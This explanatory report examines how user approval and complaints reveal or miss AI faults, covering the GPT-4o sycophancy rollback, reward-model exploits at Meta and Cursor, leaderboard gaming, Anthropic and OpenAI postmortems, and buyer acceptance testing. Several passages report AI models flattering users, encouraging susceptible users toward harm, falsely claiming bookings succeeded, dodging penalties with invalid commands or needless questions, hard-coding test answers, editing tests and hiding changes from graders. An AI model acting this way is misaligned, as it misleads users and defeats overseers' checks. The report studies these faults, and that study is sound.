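Testing on prompts where users flagged errors can also favour a newer model. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall but fail on different prompts. If the test uses only prompts where users caught the first model's errors, the second will look more accurate. OpenAI doesn't say which models gave the flagged answers, so it is unclear how much this affected the comparison with GPT-5.2.

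The larger problem is that the set contains only prompts where somebody noticed and reported an error. If GPT-5.2 gave a false answer that convinced everyone who read it, that prompt is missing, and GPT-5.4 could repeat the error or make a worse one without lowering its score. Progress on flagged errors may therefore be weak evidence of progress on convincing ones. Even two sets that both target difficult questions can give different results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on challenging conversations that users had flagged, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

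A developer could avoid depending on flags by testing a new model on a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.5, though it was looking for disallowed content, not factual errors. It took anonymised conversations broadly typical of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically.

Developers could use the same procedure to look for false claims that nobody had reported, but the grader would then have to recognise errors that users had missed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was worse at recognising errors it couldn't fix by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it preferred the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

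## What happens when user approval becomes a training reward?

Developers can also train a model directly on users' approval, but approval then becomes weaker evidence of quality. A rise in the share of thumbs-up is some evidence that a model has improved if training has not aimed at thumbs-up. Once training rewards thumbs-up, the share will tend to rise whether the model becomes more accurate or only more pleasing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies this law to AI rankings.

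Meta has used approval in both ways on its Meta AI chatbot, where users put a heart on about one in a thousand messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts these hearts. They first used it only to compare ten versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts. The predictions worked very well as a measure, with a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts when users tried each version.

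They then added the predicted hearts to the reward and trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three used fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, and in some cases said goodbye on every turn. It still ranked best of the three in the live A/B test, because the test measured hearts and users gave it more of them. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could do little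 to make the chatbot more accurate.

### How many users have to change their minds?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can give either an honest answer, which 70% of users approve, or a flattering wrong one, which 80% approve. If the reward is the share of users who approve, training favours the wrong answer. Now suppose that a share *d* of the people who approved the wrong answer later learn the truth and reverse their rating. Approval of the wrong answer falls to 0.8 × (1 − d), and the honest answer wins only if

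0.8 × (1 − d) < 0.7, or d > 12.5%

That is only ten of every hundred people who saw the wrong answer. But each of them has to discover the problem, connect it with the chatbot's advice, return to the old conversation and change the rating before the developer collects the data. If 40% of the approvers eventually learn the truth and a tenth of those change their rating, *d* is 4% and the wrong answer still has 76.8% approval. Users who quit the product because of the error also leave their old thumbs-up in place.

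### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT became more sycophantic after an update that added this kind of reward. In April 2025, the company combined several changes to its model GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

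Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' votes and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who wrote a business plan has pride at stake when judging an answer that praises it, unlike a paid rater reading about a stranger's plan.

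Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, although none of the evaluations it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so the test was not a fully independent check.

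*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. It reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the winning version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic, and that HH won because users returned to it more often. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had spent time with the model had doubts, and the company gave more weight to its metrics.

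OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By the weekend, people were posting examples of the model's excessive praise online, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. According to wording published by a user called Pliny and reported by Fortune (2025), an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" replaced one to match the user's "vibe". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

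Deployment therefore exposed a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed, and the company removed it less than a week after release. However, the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder, and it had not caused a comparable outcry.

### Why did users approve the update and then expose it?

The people who liked the update in the A/B test came from the same user base as those who ridiculed it a few days later. The reactions probably differed partly because the full release reached far more people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one user in 100,000 posts a striking example, a test on 50,000 people will probably produce none, while a full release will produce about 5,000.

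An A/B test also measures averages, so a new version can win even if a minority strongly dislikes it. Lambert suggests the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the test may have been right about the average user, and it took public complaints to reveal those failures.

Public examples also let people who were not being flattered see the flattery. Willison (2025) cited a Reddit post whose author said ChatGPT had called a "shit on a stick" business idea genius and advised spending $30,000 on it. Any reader could recognize this as bad advice. The tone was also new, so users could compare it with ChatGPT's responses from a week earlier.

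A wrong drug dose in a calm, well-organised answer has none of these features. Most readers of a screenshot wouldn't spot it, and if the previous version gave the same dose, nobody would notice a change.

Users can fail to recognise even sycophancy when they don't find it absurd. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder describes these emails as looking like positive feedback but being a warning sign, because the chatbot was validating delusions. The senders wrote to praise the product, much like the Claude users who gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

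### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how training on approval could produce a fault that most users would never see. The researchers trained small models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first but learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the user.

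The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation and encouraged them, but still gave the others appropriate advice.

Training favors this result, since the model gains approval from the 2% and loses none from the 98%. It would also be hard to detect, because the 98% would have no reason to complain and the product's overall ratings would barely change. If approval among the 2% rose from 40% to 90%, the overall figure would rise by one percentage point and look like a small improvement.

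In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see that it had. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for example by bringing up bad weather at the destination.

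The study had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Most of the background details also made susceptible users easy to identify, although the researchers report that the effect held when no user was described as gullible. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

Since then, the GPT-4o update has provided evidence from a deployed product that training on users' votes can contribute to sycophancy. It is much less clear whether any deployed model has learned to single out susceptible users. Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have published results from training on real users' behaviour, but these are mostly averages across users, which would not reveal a fault that affects only 2% of them.

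### Products that train continually on user behaviour

Cursor's results include a clear success. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

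0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The programmer gets about as much useful help with far fewer interruptions. Users are good judges of whether a suggestion is what they were about to type, so their behaviour is a sound reward for that purpose. It is a weaker guide to whether the accepted code is correct.

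Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor then began counting these examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

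Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, where cheating simply earns a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This seems right for these two cases, since a model that stops editing code is plainly less useful and leaves a trace in the logs. But they say the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. If a user accepts an edit with a hidden bug, the edit is still logged as a success.

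*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the models behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Meta found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. It relied mainly on trained annotators, who judged which reply was more engaging. It also used predictions of users' behaviour to help select training examples.

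Version 12 of Meta's chat model reduced engagement among active users by 2.9% in a live A/B test. On conversations from real users, Meta's reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

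This safeguard works because live engagement and the reward model's predictions can disagree. But both are meant to reflect how engaging the model is, so a false reply that people enjoy could raise them together.

### Public leaderboards

Companies also compete for approval outside their own products. Votes on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, produce a ranking that influences the press and the industry. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

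A developer can raise its ranking without improving its models by picking the best score from several versions. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

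Meta's entry, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on LMArena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The public version ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

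Users exposed the mismatch because they could see the difference in style. Voters had favoured that style, and a buyer relying on the ranking would have learned little about which model was more often right. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. These rules would reduce the advantage of repeated attempts, but voters could still prefer a polished wrong answer.

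### How developers try to limit the effect

Developers can wait for better evidence before they reward an answer. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor tracks how often Composer's edits remain in the user's code, and reports that this rate rose by 2.28% with real-time training. Waiting gives more users time to discover an error, which raises *d* in the example above. But a delayed measure helps only if the error affects it. An edit with an undiscovered bug stays in the code. HH reportedly won its A/B test because users came back more often. Han and colleagues say that very long-term signals such as retention are also much harder to predict from a model's answers.

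A developer can also mix approval with other rewards, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety. How well this works depends on whether the other rewards detect the fault. Suppose the reward in the example gives weight *w* to approval and the remaining weight to an accuracy check, which passes every honest answer and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The honest answer then earns more if

(1 − w) × c > 0.1 × w

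If the check catches half of the wrong answers, the honest answer earns more reward as long as approval has less than about 83% of the weight. If the check catches only 1%, approval must have less than about 9% of the weight for this to hold. Mixed rewards therefore protect well against faults that raters and automated checks can detect, but much less against errors that fool raters.

As its other main remedy, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and hold back a model over behaviour problems such as hallucination or deception, even when A/B tests looked good. An evaluation can catch a fault that users like, because it doesn't depend on their approval. But the developer has to know what to look for and then test for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-launch tests didn't cover it.

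An evaluation can also lose its value if developers train models to pass it. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their chatbot's training data, making them as much as 75% of the total in some runs. The chatbot did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity but still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

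## Which faults have user complaints exposed after testing missed them?

The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's launch tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because users complained. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts of several more faults that their tests missed. In most of these cases, users noticed the problem fairly quickly, but the developer took weeks to find the cause. Most of these faults came from product bugs or product decisions rather than from training, so raters never had a chance to judge them.

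### Anthropic's server bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models.

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. A user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there for follow-up messages, so some people had a much worse time than others.
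- **Stray characters.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- **Faulty word choice.** A model picks each next word at random from the likeliest candidates. In late August, Anthropic released new code for this step and removed an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

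Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual level of complaints, and opened an investigation late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It removed the cause of the stray characters on 2 September. On 4 September it began correcting the misrouting and removed the faulty word-choice code from Claude Haiku 3.5. It didn't remove that code from Claude Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug.

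Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With the word-choice bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so a complaint could also give them an example to study.

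Users had therefore reported the faults weeks before Anthropic identified the causes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day. Three bugs were producing different symptoms for different people, while many others saw nothing wrong, and the reports seemed to contradict one another.

The stray characters lasted eight days and the misrouting lasted 30. This may be partly because anyone can see that a Thai word doesn't belong in an English sentence. But the misrouting was also rare for most of that time, and Anthropic was already looking for faults soon after the stray characters appeared.

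### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

After these bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for three new reasons, which Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026).

One of the changes lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Anthropic made it on 4 March because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but it judged the trade-off acceptable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it on medium, which a developer who looked only at their choices might have taken for approval. After more complaints, Anthropic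 reversed the change on 7 April.

A bug in Claude Code followed on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

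Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore catch some bugs before users do, though Anthropic already knew about this bug when it ran the test and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Complaints led to this repair only indirectly, since Anthropic reports none that pointed to the word limit. If the drop means three fewer successes per hundred tasks, someone who gave Claude Code 20 tasks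 a day would have had two or three extra failures in those four days, which they could easily have attributed to chance.

### How good were the complaints?

User complaints about Claude Code were better evidence that it had declined than of why. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had weakened its models to conserve it. Anthropic denies ever doing this. The article appeared on 14 April, four days after the company fixed the memory bug but nine days before it explained the bug publicly.

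The most detailed complaint was an analysis posted under the name of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (individual actions by a coding agent, such as opening a file). It found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately, and linked this change to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of the reasoning without reducing how much Claude reasoned.

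Anthropic later confirmed that the default effort had fallen and that some sessions had lost their earlier reasoning, which supports much of the complaint. But the decline Laurenzo reported began in late February, before any of the three changes, so they can't explain all of it.

Few users keep thousands of session files or know how to analyse them, but Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending reports through the program's feedback command or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. A session that goes wrong in the same way each time is much more useful to an engineer than a complaint that "Claude feels worse".

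Complaints may also become rarer as people watch their coding agents less closely. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a person working with Claude notices a drop in quality and can correct course, but in an automated pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that came from a reward, unlike those in the Anthropic cases. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

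Users and staff noticed a larger rise in creature metaphors with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher.

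OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as training examples, and the answers that mentioned goblins taught the model to mention them more.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, a few months after the first complaints. Staff still noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

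Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to investigate, because anyone with the logs can count how often a word appears. A reward could just as easily favour unsupported confidence. Some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did so by giving hedged answers lower scores. An investigator looking for this fault would have no single word to search for, and users might like the confident answers.

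### Coding models that pass the tests without solving the task

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In programming, a model may learn to pass the automated tests without solving the problem. If a test checks that a function returns 12 for the input 3, the model can write code that returns 12 for that input and wrong answers for all others.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reports that the model sometimes hard-coded answers to pass tests after several failed attempts at a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to match its own output. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during training. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training records, and the company took partial measures against it before launch. Users still encountered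 it after launch. One complained online that Claude Code kept hard-coding the answers for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, which passed the tests, and never produced a general solution.

In this case, Anthropic knew about the fault before most users did, and their complaints could show only that the repair was incomplete. For the Claude 4 models of May 2025, Anthropic changed its training tasks and reward signal, increased monitoring and trained reviewers to recognise the hacks. It then compared the models on tasks chosen to provoke the behaviour, some of which were impossible to solve honestly. The table shows how often each model cheated, using figures Anthropic corrected in September 2025.

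| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hard tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

Cheating on the hard tasks fell by 80% to 90% as measured by the classifier, but by only about half as measured by the hidden tests, which the models couldn't see. The newer models' tricks may be harder for the classifier to recognise, or some solutions may have failed the hidden tests because of ordinary mistakes. The clearest improvement is that the Claude 4 models usually obeyed an instruction not to cheat, while the instruction had no effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

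The behaviour has become less common but hasn't disappeared. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives rates of 37.5% on impossible coding problems with an ordinary request and 20.0% when the model was told not to cheat. The problems may differ from those of 2025, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists editing or deleting tests among the behaviours Anthropic still saw in some training sessions.

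Anthropic has also seen models hide code changes from the automated grader during training. To test whether a model would disclose these changes, Anthropic (2026) gave it records of such sessions and asked it to summarize the work. Summaries by Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This suggests that users who read the summary would usually find out, but the test doesn't measure how often the model makes such changes.

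Outside evidence on blatant tampering is fairly reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents never marked a test to be skipped, and their version of the project never passed its own tests when the original tests failed. But the study confirmed some cases in which an agent claimed to have finished even though its code passed none of the hidden tests.

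Other studies have found weaknesses that users are less likely to see. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested whether agent-written tests would fail on deliberately broken code. In one task, researchers replaced the whole body of an email-handling function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because it had chosen a case where zero was the right answer. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined mocks, which stand in for real parts of a program and can let a test pass even when the real part doesn't work. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other contributors.

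Some programmers have noticed that coding agents often use mocks, since one project's standing instructions to its agent forbid nearly all of them. But it took an audit of many projects to show the pattern, because a weak test that passes looks the same as a good one to the person who requested it. More mocks don't necessarily mean worse tests.

### The cases compared

The table lists these cases alongside the GPT-4o update. Anthropic gives no separate date for the first complaints about several of the faults in Claude, because users were reporting a general decline.

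| Fault | Origin | Began | First complaints | Developer confirmed it | Repair | Why testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Reward, at least in part | 24 April 2025 | Within three days | 27 April | 28–29 April | No launch test for sycophancy |
| Misrouted requests | Product bug | 5 August 2025 | Early August | By 4 September | 4–18 September | Noisy evaluations |
| Stray characters | Product bug | 25 August 2025 | No separate date | By 2 September | 2 September | No check for unexpected characters |
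| Faulty word choice | Product bug | 25–26 August 2025 | No separate date | By 4 September | 4–12 September | Arose only in some configurations |
| Lower default effort | Product decision | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | By 7 April | 7 April | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Lost reasoning | Product bug | 26 March 2026 | No separate date | By 10 April | 10 April | Arose only after an idle hour, and experiments hid it |
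| Word limit | Product decision | 16 April 2026 | None specific to it | By 20 April | 20 April | Too few kinds of test |
| Creature metaphors | Reward | By November 2025 | November 2025 | After GPT-5.4's release | From March 2026 | No evaluation or training measure showed it |
| Cheating on tests (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Reward | During training | After release | Before release | Partial before release, more in Claude 4 | Rare in user testing, though classifiers found it |

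Six of the nine faults came from bugs or product decisions. They are good evidence that complaints can alert a developer to a problem its tests missed, but they provide no evidence about errors that fooled raters. The other three came at least partly from a training reward, and the developer found one of those first through its own monitoring. None of the nine is mainly a false statement of fact that readers found convincing.

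Anthropic and OpenAI could undo a server setting or restore an older model within about a day of deciding to, but fixing a habit learned in training required a new model or an instruction that masked it.

### What the exposed faults have in common

Most of the faults that complaints exposed were frequent or affected many people at once. The misrouting is a partial exception, but complaints about it grew enough to prompt an investigation only in late August, and the traffic change then made it much worse. Most of the faults were also departures from behavior that users remembered. People who had worked with Claude Code in February could tell it was different in March. If it had always reasoned at medium effort, they would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

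Complaints also expose a fault more easily when users can show it to other people. A screenshot is enough to show a goblin, a stray Thai word or absurd praise. The loss of reasoning was harder to demonstrate and required long session records or a reproducible example.

The published cases can't show how many faults lack these features, because developers can only write about faults that somebody found. Suppose a developer's models have 100 conspicuous faults and 100 subtle ones, and complaints expose 80 of the conspicuous ones and five of the subtle ones. The developer's record will then contain 85 faults, all caught by users and 94% of them conspicuous. A reader might conclude that complaints work very well and that subtle faults are rare, although users missed 115 of the 200 faults.

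Developers also choose which faults to write about. The dates and explanations in these cases come mainly from the companies themselves, which have more reason to disclose a fault the press has already covered than one nobody noticed.

Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5 gives a rough idea of which faults user complaints miss, because it covers both complaints and a separate search for faults. People who tried the model before its release complained of confident claims that it later took back, sometimes with theatrical apologies. Anthropic also ran an automated review of about one and a half million training sessions, including the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The clearest problem in that review was confident answers that the reasoning didn't support. In one example, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then told the user it had worked out how the shape would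 fold. The two sets of findings needn't match, since pilot users and training sessions involve different tasks. But pilot users could complain about the retracted claims because they could see from the retractions that something had been wrong, while the puzzle answer came with no such signal.

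## How can a business test a language-model application before accepting it?

Before agreeing to use a language-model application, a business can run an acceptance test rather than wait for complaints. Its staff run the application on cases whose right answers they already know and check every result, including convincing ones that no user would question. Most buyers keep their tests private, but Ontario's Auditor General has described one in detail.

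### Ontario's test of AI scribes

AI scribes record a consultation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose vendors of these systems. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. They found faults in the notes of all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve:

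- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" or a referral that nobody had discussed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

The evaluators could tell that the drug in one of these notes was wrong because they knew what the recording contained, but a doctor reading the note a month later could not tell from the text. Yet accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points available, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could have passed with a zero for accuracy.

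Vendors also produced the notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' unverified claims matters more than the invented details. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, and that such tools change quickly.

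Ontario's evaluators found the errors, and the scoring rule then made them almost irrelevant. A buyer can reduce this risk by working in the following order:

1. Define what counts as an error and what each kind costs.
2. Draw test cases from real work.
3. Establish the right answers without the model's help.
4. Choose reviewers or an LLM judge, and measure how many errors they miss.
5. Set the pass rule before anyone sees the results.
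6. Run a limited pilot.

### Defining errors and their costs

An overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant answers 10,000 customer enquiries a month. If 3% of the answers contain a small mistake that costs $2 to fix, those mistakes cost $600 a month. If another 0.1% promise a refund or a rate that the business has to honour, at $5,000 each, they cost $50,000 a month. A buyer who counts both kinds together will see 96.9% accuracy and may be satisfied.

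IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses "hard gates", which are failures so harmful that the application must not produce any in the test, however well it does otherwise. In Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, an application passes by default if 95% of its responses are safe, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation.

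Buyers can find it hard to write down their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who used language models at work grade a model's output. The model had been asked to list the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. Five of the nine added or reinterpreted criteria while grading, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Two of them at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to accept lists in which most of the entries were proper nouns.

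Some of this drift is useful, because people notice kinds of error they hadn't thought of. But those two practitioners lowered the standard to fit what the model produced. A buyer can get the benefit and limit the harm by grading a practice batch, settling the criteria, and then grading fresh answers. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. IMDA also recommends setting thresholds before the test, and allows changes afterwards only with a justification, such as a new downstream safeguard.

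### Drawing cases and establishing the right answers

Test cases should look like the work the application will do. IMDA gives the example of a tool for medical documents, which a buyer should test on realistic clinical summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. The cases should also include awkward inputs, such as misspelled or ambiguous requests.

It helps to keep two separate sets of test cases. The first is a random sample of past work, which shows how often the application will fail in ordinary use. The calculations below apply only to this kind of sample. The second contains rare and difficult cases, and shows whether the application fails where failure would be most expensive. If the buyer mixes the two, the resulting error rate describes neither ordinary nor difficult work. The vendor should not see either set before the test.

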